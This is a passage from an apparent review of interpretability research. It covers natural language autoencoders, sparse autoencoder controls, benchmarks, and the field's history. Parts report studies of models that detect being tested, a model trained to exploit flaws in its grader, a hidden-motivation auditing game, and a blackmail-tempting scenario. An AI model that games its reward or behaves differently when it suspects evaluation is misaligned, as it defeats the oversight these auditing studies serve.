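| attributes typical for the name | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.72 |
| attributes shuffled | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| made-up names and attributes | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

With shuffled attributes, the verbaliser's answers matched the original, stereotypical attributes better than the ones the target had learned, so it was mostly guessing from the names. Without the other two rows, the 0.72 would look like evidence that the verbaliser could read what the target had learned from its internal states.

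It is less clear that the verbaliser caused the zeros. The target had learned the facts, but the activations given to the verbaliser may not have contained them. In a follow-up with made-up people, a linear probe trained on the target's activations found the right attribute only 18 to 38% of the time, with at most ten possible answers for each attribute. The reverse experiment avoids this problem because the verbaliser had learned about the made-up people and the target had not. The verbaliser still gave the "right" answer 12 to 45% of the time, depending on the attribute. Some of these answers may have been lucky guesses from a short list, but none of them can have come from the target.

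These experiments did not include natural language autoencoders, which pair the verbaliser with a reconstructor. Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, provide the best evidence that these can convey privileged information. They used three copies of each of four models, and retrained each copy to hint at a different secret word ("moon", "ship" or "snow") without ever saying it. The verbalisers had learned only from the original models. Where the three copies of a model received identical text, the descriptions named the copy's own word at 12 to 25% of positions and another copy's word at no more than 2.8%. The verbaliser could not have worked out which word belonged to which copy from the text or from what it already knew.

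In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age group, the period of a book and an essay writer's native language. For almost all of the 32 ways they asked, the model was more accurate when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text. They conclude that the activations contain knowledge the model can't or won't report. But the verbaliser is a retrained copy of the same model, so it may have become better at guessing such things from whatever text can still be recovered from the activation, an explanation that is less plausible for the secret words.

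### What a reconstruction score can't certify

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves that no score for rebuilding activations, even a perfect one, can guarantee that a reader will learn the truth from the descriptions. Suppose that a verbaliser swaps the words "copyright" and "trademark", and the reconstructor swaps them back before it rebuilds the activation. Every reconstruction is exactly as good as before, but anyone who reads the descriptions is misled about the subject. The same holds for any consistent exchange of words.

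The proof shows only what is possible, not what training tends to produce, and Denamganaï accepts that reconstruction and readability may go together in practice. But an experiment by Zhang and Turner gives reason for concern. They started one autoencoder from deliberately implausible summaries. By Denamganaï's account, it ended up explaining 68% of the variance, nearly the same as the 70% for a normal autoencoder, but a judge found only 0.7% of its claims plausible, compared with 7.6% for the normal one.

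To measure what a reader does learn, Denamganaï set up line-ups, using real chatbot conversations and Anthropic's published autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B:

1. A language model writes a short, true account of one aspect of a conversation, such as what the user asked for.
2. It then writes up to eight rivals by changing one or two claims, for instance turning a "reality-shifting" adventure into a "time-traveling" one.
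3. A judge model reads the verbaliser's description of one activation near the end of the conversation and picks the account that fits it.
4. The judge repeats the task with a description from a different conversation. This gives a floor, since some rivals look wrong without any evidence.

The score is the share of rivals that rank below the true account, with ties counting as half. The useful part is the gain over the floor:

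gain = (score − floor) ÷ (1 − floor)

For Qwen, the judge scored 0.615 with the right description and 0.563 with the wrong one, a gain of 0.052 out of a possible 0.437, or 12%. For Gemma, the gain was about 25%. When the judge read the conversation itself, the gain was 92 to 100%. The descriptions were much better at distinguishing one conversation from another, and the score for Qwen was 0.857 when the wrong accounts came from other conversations. Training rewards a description for fitting its own activation, but never for ruling out a similar but false account.

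The comparison with the full conversation overstates the verbaliser's failure. The line-ups kept only rivals that a judge with access to the conversation had rejected, so a reader of the conversation was bound to do well. A single activation also can't be expected to hold every detail of a long exchange. A linear probe on Qwen's activations gained only 17%, which suggests that many of the details were missing from the activations or hard to extract from them.

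In another experiment, the activations contained information that the descriptions omitted. The models answered multiple-choice questions after a hint, such as a professor's opinion, that pointed to one option. Running each question again without the hint showed whether the hint had changed the answer. A linear probe could tell the two cases apart from the activation just before the answer, with an AUC of 0.72 to 0.87 depending on the model and question set. (The AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.) Yet none of the 465 descriptions for Qwen or the 630 for Gemma mentioned a hint; they described the question and its topic.

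Bazzani and Mossing ran a similar test on Qwen3-8B and found that scores stopped improving early in training, whatever changes they made to the method. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done otherwise. Denamganaï's probes suggest instead that the activation contains the information but the verbaliser leaves it out, at least for the two models in that study.

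### False details and reliable themes

Verbalisers also invent things, which researchers call confabulation. The Qwen verbaliser's description for a text stating that Jonn Hart is the stage name of Di'Jonn Grizzell contained three other names, including "Kristopher Ellis". The example comes from *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026), which used a language model to check every claim in such descriptions against the source text. For the four autoencoders that Anthropic released, 76 to 93% of the claims were either unsupported or contradicted by the text. But a judge using only the description picked the text's true continuation from ten candidates at least 96.6% of the time. The descriptions therefore contain a lot of real information mixed with false detail.

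The 76 to 93% is not quite an error rate, because a statement about what the model predicts next may be true of the activation and still count as unsupported if it isn't in the source text.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reported this weakness themselves and studied when it occurs. In descriptions of Claude Opus 4.6's activations, claims about a text's theme were correct more often than claims about its details. For a passage on Korean dynastic records, the verbaliser's description had the right subject but included a source that did not appear in the passage. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true. They advise reading for repeated themes and distrusting names and quotations.

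The reconstructor is a weak check on individual claims. On average, deleting a true claim from a description harmed reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether a particular claim was true. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) tests claims by reversing them one at a time. It warns that the effect can look several times larger if an edit changes more than the intended claim.

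Paraphrasing the descriptions barely hurt reconstruction in Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' autoencoders, so the autoencoders are unlikely to be swapping words for one another wholesale. The test doesn't measure whether the claims are true. For one of the two models, Denamganaï found that a reconstructor from an unrelated autoencoder could use the descriptions in the line-ups just as well as the verbaliser's own reconstructor could.

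All these checks concern claims about the input. Researchers most want to test claims about the model's reasoning, and for those Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rely on other methods. In one case, a rigged calculator returned 492 for a sum, but Claude Opus 4.6 gave the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool. An attribution graph independently showed an "ends in 91" feature from before the tool call outweighing the tool's result.

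Another of their successes is more ambiguous. They studied a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had learned about supposed flaws in its grading system from documents on a fictitious Oxford study, and had been trained to exploit them. The descriptions sometimes named the study, although the autoencoder's training data did not include those documents. However, the verbaliser began as a copy of the altered model, so it had already learned about the study. The descriptions are still useful for auditing what the model has learned, but they are weaker evidence that it was representing the study at that moment.

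### Testing for test awareness

Anthropic wants to know whether Claude suspects that it is being tested, because a model that suspects a test may behave better than usual. Nobody can observe this suspicion directly, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed conditions that should strengthen or weaken it and checked whether the descriptions changed accordingly. They sampled 50 tokens from each of Claude Opus 4.6's responses and counted a response as "aware" if at least one description referred to a test.

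They counted the model as aware of being tested in two of 50 coding sessions from ordinary use, and both were conversations about designing tests. The rate was above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test in its written response. Next, they steered the model by adding or subtracting a direction computed from a prompt stating that the model was being tested. On all six evaluations they tried, adding the direction raised the measured awareness and subtracting it lowered the awareness. Finally, they had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more like real requests. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same on every one, though several of the differences were within the noise.

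The steering result is the most useful of the three because adding a direction changes the activation without changing the prompt. Comparing tests with real use, or rewriting prompts, changes the text, so a verbaliser that recovered exam-like wording from the activation could produce the same pattern even if the model did not represent the conversation as a test. Steering shows that the descriptions depend on something inside the model, although they could reflect the general idea of testing rather than a representation of the present conversation as a test.

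*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes the related objection that the three checks support the existence of the state but do not test the verbaliser's description of it. For example, if a description reads "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me", the checks support "constructed scenario" much more than "manipulate". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also warn against reading the rates as degrees of belief. In a scenario that tempts the model to blackmail someone, the descriptions revealed less awareness than the model's written response did, apparently because the 50 sampled tokens mostly missed the relevant passage.

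### Attempts to reduce invented content

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. But when Lek and colleagues retrained autoencoders for three open models in September 2026, unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved. They traced part of the problem to the reward. For example, if an activation is equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1), any guess of length 1 has an average squared error of 2. The description "horizontal" correctly rules out the last two, but guessing either of the others still gives an error of 0 half the time and 4 the other half. The average is still 2, so the description adds nothing to the reward even though it is true and informative.

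Their alternative, Flow-NLA, also gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation and has it remove the noise. If the noisy copy is (0.6, 0.6), it is equally close to (1, 0) and (0, 1), but the reconstructor can use the word "horizontal" to choose (1, 0). On all three models, Flow-NLA kept most of the gain in useful information while limiting the growth of unsupported claims. Lek and colleagues point out that the new reward could still favour an unsupported phrase that helped predict the activation.

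*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026), published the same month, uses one model to reconstruct the source text from an activation. A separate model then answers questions using only that reconstruction, which a researcher can read and check. Training favours reconstructions that preserve the gist, the details, and the names and numbers. The method beat the best earlier verbaliser by up to 17.1 percentage points on questions about the gist and 9.3 on details, and it invented patients' names far less often on clinical summaries. But its text was more repetitive, and for Llama 3.1 8B the share of reconstructions made up largely of repeated phrases rose from 0.6% to 28%. Because the method is designed to recover the input, it offers no direct way to learn what the model being explained concluded from it.

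In November, Bazzani and Mossing tried rewarding a verbaliser for true claims and penalising it for false ones. Doing this throughout training made the descriptions vague and full of hedges. When they did it only for the last 50 of 550 rounds, the checkable claims became substantially more accurate, with little harm on most other tests. But a judge can only reward claims that it can check against the text, which excludes claims about the model's plans or suspicions.

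## Whether concept explanations beat simpler tools and random controls

The concepts that sparse autoencoders find, like claims about a model's plans, can't be checked against known correct answers. Since 2025, several groups have therefore tested explanation methods indirectly. Some apply a method to an untrained network and see whether it still finds convincing concepts. Others compare a method with a simpler tool on a practical task.

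### Concepts in untrained networks

An untrained language model has random weights, so it can't have learned what a legal clause or a film review is. One control is therefore to run the explanation method on an untrained model. If it finds equally convincing concepts, finding them in a trained model is not evidence that training put them there. Control tasks for probes differ in that they randomise the labels instead of the network.

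Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested sparse autoencoders for Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with the same model before training and with copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance. A language model described 100 random features from each autoencoder, and a judge used the descriptions to recognise activating tokens (the fuzzing test). The scores for the trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model, but the random versions scored lower in the smallest.

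Heap and colleagues also fed the trained model fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, so that a word had a different vector each time it occurred. The scores fell almost to chance. In the random networks, a word such as "lobster" always starts from the same vector, so it probably leaves a recognisable trace in later layers. A feature that fires on this trace is easy to describe correctly.

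The features of the trained and random models did differ. Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely a feature's activation was spread over different tokens. Entropy is 0 for a feature that fires on one token and ln 4 ≈ 1.39 for one that fires equally on four. It rose in later layers of the trained models but stayed low in the random ones, because most of their features responded to only one or a few words. Training had produced more complex features, but the fuzzing score did not reflect this difference.

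Heap and colleagues conclude only that a high average score does not prove learning, because a random network still carries the structure of its input forward and an autoencoder may describe that structure accurately. They also cite a study of chess-playing transformers in which autoencoders found considerably more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones, which shows that comparison with random networks can support the method.

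Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model unchanged and randomised part of the autoencoder. One version froze the dictionary's directions at their random starting values. Another froze the encoder weights, which largely determine when each feature fires. A third let the directions move but kept their similarity to the starting values at 0.8 or more. The table gives the main comparison on real activations.

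| Measure | Ordinary autoencoder | Partly random autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| score of the automated descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| detecting labelled concepts from a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| making targeted edits to the model's knowledge | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The limit of 0.8 leaves directions room to change substantially. A direction with that similarity to its starting direction can have a similarity of 0.6 to any direction perpendicular to that start, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. By comparison, two random directions in Gemma-2-2B's residual stream, which has 2,304 dimensions, typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The third version could therefore learn a good deal, so the two versions with completely frozen parts are more informative controls.

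Korznikov and colleagues also tested autoencoders on artificial activations, each built from about 20 of 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space. When some directions were common and most were rare, as in real text, four autoencoder designs each explained 71% of the variance. TopK found 43% of the directions, but the other three found only 7 to 9%, almost all of them common ones. When every direction was equally common, TopK found 99.9%. Autoencoders can therefore find the true directions, but good reconstruction does not guarantee that they will, even when the activations are built to fit the superposition hypothesis.

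### The dead salmon

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and ran a standard analysis. Parts of the salmon's brain seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The analysis tested a great many points in the brain without correcting for the number of comparisons. If each point has a 5% chance of a false alarm, 1,000 points will produce about 50.

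*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the exercise with a BERT model whose weights are all random. The researchers ran 300 film-review sentences through it and looked for correlations between the reviews' sentiment and the main directions of variation in each layer. Some correlations passed the usual 5% threshold, though a correction for multiple comparisons would remove them. A probe trained on the same activations also predicted sentiment better than chance, which is harder to dismiss. The probe's success is real because words such as "awful" affect the activations even in a random network, but it isn't evidence that the network computes sentiment.

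The proposed remedy is to run the whole analysis again on B randomised copies of the network. In its standard form, the test then gives:

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as high) ÷ (B + 1)

If none of 20 randomised copies matches the trained network, p is 1 ÷ 21 ≈ 0.048. Researchers can also randomise a single layer to see whether it contributes anything, or use a partly trained model to see when a concept appears. When applied to probes, the test removed some false discoveries and made many of the remaining effects much smaller.

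*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues more broadly that random controls are not enough, because several incompatible explanations may fit the same trained network. Suppose a model has two separate routes to the answer "Paris", each sufficient on its own. A researcher who isolates one route will find that it produces the right answer and may call it the mechanism, and a colleague who isolates the other can do the same. More data of the same kind won't resolve the disagreement. The researchers would need a different intervention, such as switching off both routes, or they should report every explanation that fits.

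One reply is that a network does implement a particular algorithm, however hard it is to find. The paper accepts that this may be true, but points out that researchers still need evidence that singles the algorithm out. Another reply is that scientists can choose the simplest explanation. That helps, but earlier experiments on small networks found many incompatible circuits that were all faithful and minimal. The paper exempts exploratory work, which is meant to suggest hypotheses, but not practical benchmarks, because a tool can do well on a task for reasons unrelated to its explanation.

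### Detecting and steering known concepts

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is the most widely discussed practical benchmark. It took 500 concepts from published descriptions of autoencoder features for Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, a choice that should have favoured autoencoders. GPT-4o mini wrote passages containing each concept. Methods other than autoencoders learned from 144 examples per concept, and the detection test used about 72 more, including difficult ones in which a related word had a different sense.

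For steering, each method altered the model's replies to ordinary instructions. A judge model gave every reply 0, 1 or 2 points for the presence of the concept, for relevance to the instruction and for fluency, and combined them:

score = 3 ÷ (1/concept + 1/relevance + 1/fluency)

A relevant, fluent reply with only a hint of the concept gets 3 ÷ (1 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 1.5, and a zero on any of the three scores makes the total zero. The table gives averages over two layers of each model.

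| Method | Detection (AUC, 0.5 = guessing) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| prompting a language model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, which retrains a small set of added weights | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| autoencoder feature that the description belongs to | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| autoencoder feature chosen with the labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
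| linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| counting words | 0.914 | not tested |

Subtracting one average from another beat the autoencoders on both tasks. The autoencoders did worse partly because of their descriptions, since using labelled examples to choose the feature raised detection from 0.695 to 0.917. But the detection test seems easy, because a classifier that only counts words did nearly as well as the best methods. A detector could also have scored higher by recognising the writer's style, because GPT-4o mini wrote the passages with the concept, while Gemma itself wrote the ordinary passages without it.

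The linear probe is among the best methods for detection but among the worst for steering, so success at one task doesn't reliably predict success at the other. Similarly, Munigety found that when the prompts changed, name-detecting features in GPT-2 kept firing in much the same pattern but affected the answer much less.

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue that *AxBench* understated how well autoencoders can steer. When they selected and labelled features with their own supervised procedure, autoencoders steered nearly as well as LoRA, which confirms that the choice of feature was a large part of the problem. However, LoRA scored well below prompting in the original benchmark, and a supervised procedure sacrifices one of the main advantages of autoencoders, that they learn without labels.

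### Autoencoders against ordinary probes

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested whether autoencoders help developers who can already choose among several other tools. The study applied five ordinary kinds of classifier to a model's activations on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines. The autoencoder probes used only the 16 or 128 features that differed most between the two classes. For each task, a program picked the method that did best on validation data and then recorded its score on separate test data, so the test results could not influence the choice.

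With plenty of training data, the program chose an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and having that option slightly lowered the average score. Kantamneni and colleagues had expected autoencoders to help more under difficult conditions, because a probe that uses a few meaningful features should be less likely to fit accidental patterns. They tried as few as two training examples, very unequal classes, up to half the labels flipped, and test sentences in another language. The autoencoders did not improve results on average in any of these settings, and on unfamiliar text they often did worse than ordinary logistic regression.

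The features' descriptions did help to explain one failure, in which a probe for the phrase "living room" relied partly on a feature described as "objects and materials related to scientific experiments". Keeping only the most relevant feature raised the probe's AUC on unfamiliar text by 0.024. The team also used features to find misleading patterns and bad labels in datasets, but simple methods without an autoencoder gave similar results. In a later post, *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, they recall being "initially tricked by promising results" that disappeared when they found a stronger baseline.

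*Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) tested the same idea on a safety problem. The team trained probes to detect harmful intent in users' prompts and tested them on new jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. An ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect, and the autoencoder probes did worse. This was one of several disappointing results that led the team to change its research priorities.

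Sam Marks, a co-developer of natural language autoencoders, objected that such experiments don't test how well an autoencoder separates a model's activations. Even if it separated them perfectly, a probe restricted to a few features might not generalise better than an unrestricted one. Neel Nanda of DeepMind replied that a small gap would have been acceptable, but a large one suggests that the autoencoder failed to find the right concept. Both points seem right, but an autoencoder that does badly at recognising harmful intent is still a poor choice for monitoring it.

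Another commenter in the thread with Marks suggested that a model's concept of harm may differ slightly from the definition behind the labels. An autoencoder that captured the model's concept would then score worse than a probe trained on the human one, even though the autoencoder described the model more accurately. A fairer test of that accuracy would be to predict whether the model will refuse a request, instead of whether people consider it harmful.

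### Neurons that need no training

Shone and Dunlap tested whether a model's own neurons could replace probes and autoencoders, without the labelled examples that probes need or the dictionary that autoencoders need. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search selected the neurons, using the passages that activated them most strongly, their automated descriptions and the words that their outputs promote.

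The selected neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Their outputs worked about as well as trained methods when used as steering vectors. We would expect these results if neurons have readable effects but no single neuron covers everything that people call harmful. Using selected neurons would be most helpful where labels are scarce. The steering result doesn't show that neurons work as well as prompting, which on average beat all the trained steering directions in *AxBench*.

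Shone and Dunlap also compared the neurons of retrained models with those of the originals. The comparison helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. It also helped show that most of the "unlearning" methods they tested, which are supposed to remove hazardous cybersecurity knowledge, appear to hide it instead.

### Finding something nobody has named

Researchers can detect a known concept by training a probe on examples of it. They can't do this for discovery, because they don't yet know what they're looking for and so can't label examples. To test discovery fairly, they must hide something, let investigators search for it, and record how often they succeed and how many false leads they follow. Discovery methods also have different competitors, including reading the model's outputs, searching its training data and asking another language model to look for patterns.

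OpenAI has used sparse autoencoders to investigate why a model misbehaved without having to guess the cause in advance. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, describe how their group compared the model before and after the training that made it misbehave, starting with the features whose activations had changed most. At Anthropic, natural language autoencoders helped researchers find the training data that led an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 to reply in the wrong language.

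The clearest numbers come from Anthropic's auditing game. Researchers had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to have one hidden motivation behind dozens of odd behaviours, including putting chocolate in every recipe, asking for tips and breaking coding conventions. An auditing agent had to find the motivation, not just list the behaviours. In earlier rounds, tools had succeeded by leading auditors to the training data responsible, and Marks notes that a simple search of that data by meaning also worked well. The new test therefore included auditors without access to the data. Those with natural language autoencoders found the motivation 12 to 15% of the time, while those without them succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

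That is at least a fourfold improvement on a task where a probe would be no use. The auditors still failed at least 85% of the time, and the result comes from one artificially altered model, which Anthropic itself calls a toy case. Such models may also be unusually easy to interpret. According to *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), training on a narrow subject changes a model's activations even on the first few tokens of unrelated text, and adding this change to the activations makes the model write text similar to its training data. An auditor who has the original model can find the change by subtracting its activations from the altered model's, so a verbaliser should have to beat that method as well.

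The auditing result also needs a control, because the verbaliser may have relied on prior knowledge to name the motivation. The same doubt arose over the fictitious Oxford study. Researchers could give the verbaliser activations from the unaltered Claude Haiku 3.5 on the same conversations and check whether it still names the motivation.

Marks sees most of the promise in a different situation, where researchers know about an unwanted concept but can't collect examples that isolate it. In one experiment, a classifier of biographies used gender as a shortcut. Marks and colleagues read descriptions of the autoencoder features behind its decisions and removed the features related to gender, without using gender labels. It later turned out that deleting gendered words also worked well. The test would be more convincing with a concept that has no telltale words, such as the difference between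 a model reporting what it believes and reporting what it expects the user to believe.

Cost is another gap in these comparisons. Munigety estimated that a monitor built from autoencoder features would cut the cost of errors from $1,000 to $8.96 per 1,000 queries, assuming that 2% of answers are wrong and each missed error costs $50. But the $1,000 is the cost with no monitor, so the saving doesn't show that the features are better value than a probe. A natural language autoencoder requires far more computing. To measure how much it helps auditors, researchers would have to give auditors without it the same amount of computing to use on longer conversations with the model or many more attempts.

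## Who did the research and why its attention moved

Researchers changed methods several times between 2015 and 2026. Some changes followed experiments that gave evidence against the old method. Others came when newcomers brought different aims, or when new models or larger budgets became available. Dates help to separate these causes, since a tool can't be the reason for a method that predates it.

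### Two communities

Academics in natural language processing (NLP) published the first focused studies of linguistic structure in neural networks around 2016, mostly on LSTMs. Many of them struggled to find an audience until the first BlackboxNLP workshop in 2018, according to *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024). The workshop immediately became one of the most popular at the conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), and in 2020 the main ACL conference added a track for interpretability. These researchers published through peer review, and many of their questions, such as how a network keeps track of a plural subject, came from linguistics.

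Another community began with image classifiers. Between March 2020 and April 2021, Chris Olah and others at OpenAI published the Circuits thread, a series of essays in the online journal Distill. Several of them moved to Anthropic and in 2021 turned to language models in a new series, the *Transformer Circuits Thread*. Its stated purpose is to understand models in order to plan for safe AI. testingthewaters quotes an early statement of the same aim by Elhage and colleagues, who hoped to anticipate safety problems in models not yet built.

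Many members of this second community came from outside NLP, and some from outside machine learning. They joined because they feared that language models could threaten human survival. Until mid-2023 they mostly shared results on forums such as LessWrong, on chat servers and at invitation-only workshops. Some opposed publication because it might help developers build dangerous systems. Some still share work informally; Ayonrinde and Lindsey, for example, present their improved J-lens in a bulletin meant to be read like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. Readers get results early this way, but no referee has checked whether the findings are new.

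The origin in vision research had lasting effects. By Saphra's count, papers at a leading machine learning conference in 2020 were more than three times as likely to cite the main computer vision conference as any ACL conference. In vision, explaining a network usually meant making a heatmap of important pixels. Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish the study of circuits from this work. Looking inside the network was a departure from usual practice in vision but was normal in language research, so Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that the newcomers were continuing an existing field without knowing it.

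### What "mechanistic" means

Saphra and Wiegreffe find four uses of the word:

- research that identifies causal mechanisms inside a network;
- any research that describes a network's internals;
- any research by members of the community that grew out of the Circuits thread;
- all interpretability research, especially on language models.

Whether a study counts as mechanistic can depend on which meaning of the term is used. Lakretz and colleagues' 2019 paper fits the causal definition because they ablated the number units of an LSTM and traced the connections that controlled them, although the paper came from academic NLP before the term existed. A labelled dictionary of autoencoder features doesn't fit that definition until someone intervenes on the features, but many people would call it mechanistic.

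Some researchers want an even stricter definition, which requires a complete causal path from input to output. That would exclude induction heads, one of the Transformer Circuits Thread's best-known findings. These attention heads help a model continue "ABABA" with "B" by finding an earlier "A" and attending to the token after it. A complete account would also have to explain how the model recognises the repeating pattern and turns the attended token into a prediction.

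Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, avoided a technical definition of mechanistic interpretability in his popular 2022 guide and pointed to the field's culture and "research taste". He credited the method of swapping activations between two runs to a model-editing paper, and counted the method as mechanistic but not the paper. Two other groups had already used the technique on neural networks in 2020. The community has since adopted gradient-based importance scores, which are closely related to the heatmaps that the name "mechanistic" was meant to exclude.

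The technical difference between the communities was one of emphasis. Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi (2021), in *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models*, compared twelve kinds of method for studying neurons. They classified only two, ablation and the method Dai and colleagues used to find "knowledge neurons", as connecting a neuron to the model's predictions. This classification understates how often academics intervened, because it counts Bau and colleagues' search across several models as non-causal even though they later erased the neurons they found. Still, Saphra and Wiegreffe accept that mechanistic researchers have more often used interventions to back up their readings of attention heads.

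### Old ideas under new names

By 2023 academics were complaining publicly that the newcomers ignored their work. Belinkov wrote that one prominent paper had failed to engage with about five years of research on its subject, and Jacob Andreas joked about the time of year "when we reinvent probing again". Saphra and Wiegreffe belong to the academic community and rely partly on such posts, so their history is not neutral, but the dates of the publications they cite mostly support it.

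| Idea | In academic language research | In mechanistic interpretability |
|---|---|---|
| meaning as directions that can be added | word embeddings, 2013 | refusal as a single direction, 2024 |
| reading properties from hidden states with a classifier | 2016 | probes for truth, 2023–2024 |
| sparse codes for language representations | 2018 | sparse autoencoders, 2023 |

Later work added to the earlier research it resembled. Finding one direction that controls whether a chatbot refuses a request is much harder than adding word vectors. Induction heads were also new to academics, who had described individual attention heads but not how pairs of them work together.

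The separation probably harmed experimental controls most. By 2018 academics had found that some probes seemed to extract more information from random embeddings than from trained ones, and Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks a year later. Bricken and colleagues trained a dictionary on a transformer with shuffled weights in 2023, but Heap and colleagues' broader comparison with random networks came only in 2025, after a year of heavy investment in autoencoders. Anyone who knew the probing literature would have had reason to ask for such a comparison sooner.

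Money and training brought the communities closer. Charities associated with effective altruism, a movement concerned partly with catastrophic risks, gave millions of dollars in grants for mechanistic interpretability, and a mentoring programme called MATS has brought in newcomers since 2021. Academics increasingly called their own work mechanistic interpretability, which Saphra and Wiegreffe attribute partly to funding and students' enthusiasm. In January 2025, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) brought together authors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, nonprofit groups and universities.

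### New models, open weights and budgets

Four material changes might explain the changes of method without any appeal to evidence. The table compares their dates.

| Material change | Date | Method it might explain | Method's start |
|---|---|---|---|
| transformers replaced LSTMs | from 2017 | probes on whole layers | 2016 |
| developers released model weights | BERT, 2018 | layer-by-layer studies of BERT | 2019 |
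| language models could write good descriptions | GPT-4, 2023 | automated descriptions of neurons | 2023 |
| laboratories paid for very large dictionaries | 2024 | sparse autoencoders for language models | 2023 |

The transformer changed what researchers studied, because it has feed-forward neurons in place of the LSTM's memory cells. It can't have caused the move from single neurons to whole layers, since probing is older. Work on LSTMs also continued after the transformer appeared, including a 2019 study by Lakretz and colleagues and papers from the same year on both sides of the main dispute over attention weights.

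Open weights mattered more for who could take part. Feldhus and Kopf list 16 studies that describe parts of language models, and the models named all belong to the GPT-2, Pythia, Llama and Gemma families, which anyone can download. So outsiders could check claims quickly. When Goodfire reported in November 2026 that a model needs few of its neurons at a time, inneratom-ai tested the idea on other open models within the month. But open weights are equally useful for work with neurons, probes and autoencoders, so they don't explain why researchers preferred one to another.

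Automated descriptions are the clearest case of a method that became possible only with a new tool. Mu and Andreas already wanted richer descriptions of neurons in 2020, but had to build them from a fixed list of concepts. Language models wrote the descriptions in 14 of the 16 studies in Feldhus and Kopf's list, all from 2023 or later. People wrote them in the other two, both of which explained circuits.

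Autoencoder research began without large budgets but needed them to scale up. Cunningham and colleagues trained their first dictionaries on small Pythia models, while only large companies could train the far bigger ones for Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4. Google then released its Gemma Scope dictionaries, which let others study features without paying to train their own dictionaries. Chanin and colleagues used them to document absorption. Cost is also a reason to return to neurons because, as Shone and Dunlap point out, a model's own neurons need no extra training.

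Reputation seems to have mattered as well. Saphra and Wiegreffe observe that work from Anthropic often sets the community's agenda, and they list 11 follow-ups to Bricken and colleagues' autoencoder paper, all from 2024. The original results were striking enough to justify follow-up, but they came from a one-layer transformer, and most tests of whether autoencoders beat simpler tools came after the rush of follow-up work. The neuron revival has also attracted interest from OpenAI. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*, the company held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

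### Doubts about practical influence

Academic researchers, as well as companies, wanted useful results. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues report growing concern that much of the research has had no practical impact. Their group includes Saphra, Wiegreffe, Geva and Tenney, who helped build the academic field and share the concern. The group thinks the field lacks suitable standards more than it lacks methods, and proposes judging a finding by whether it leads to concrete decisions outside interpretability research.

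A Stanford blog post, *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, argues that it is unfair to say the research has had no influence. It notes that in 2013 Zeiler and Fergus used an explanation method to design a record-setting image classifier, and that induction heads later inspired better designs for state space models, an alternative to transformers. These examples show that interpretability research has sometimes improved models, but not how often, because a list of successes leaves out the studies that nobody used.

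### The turn to practical use

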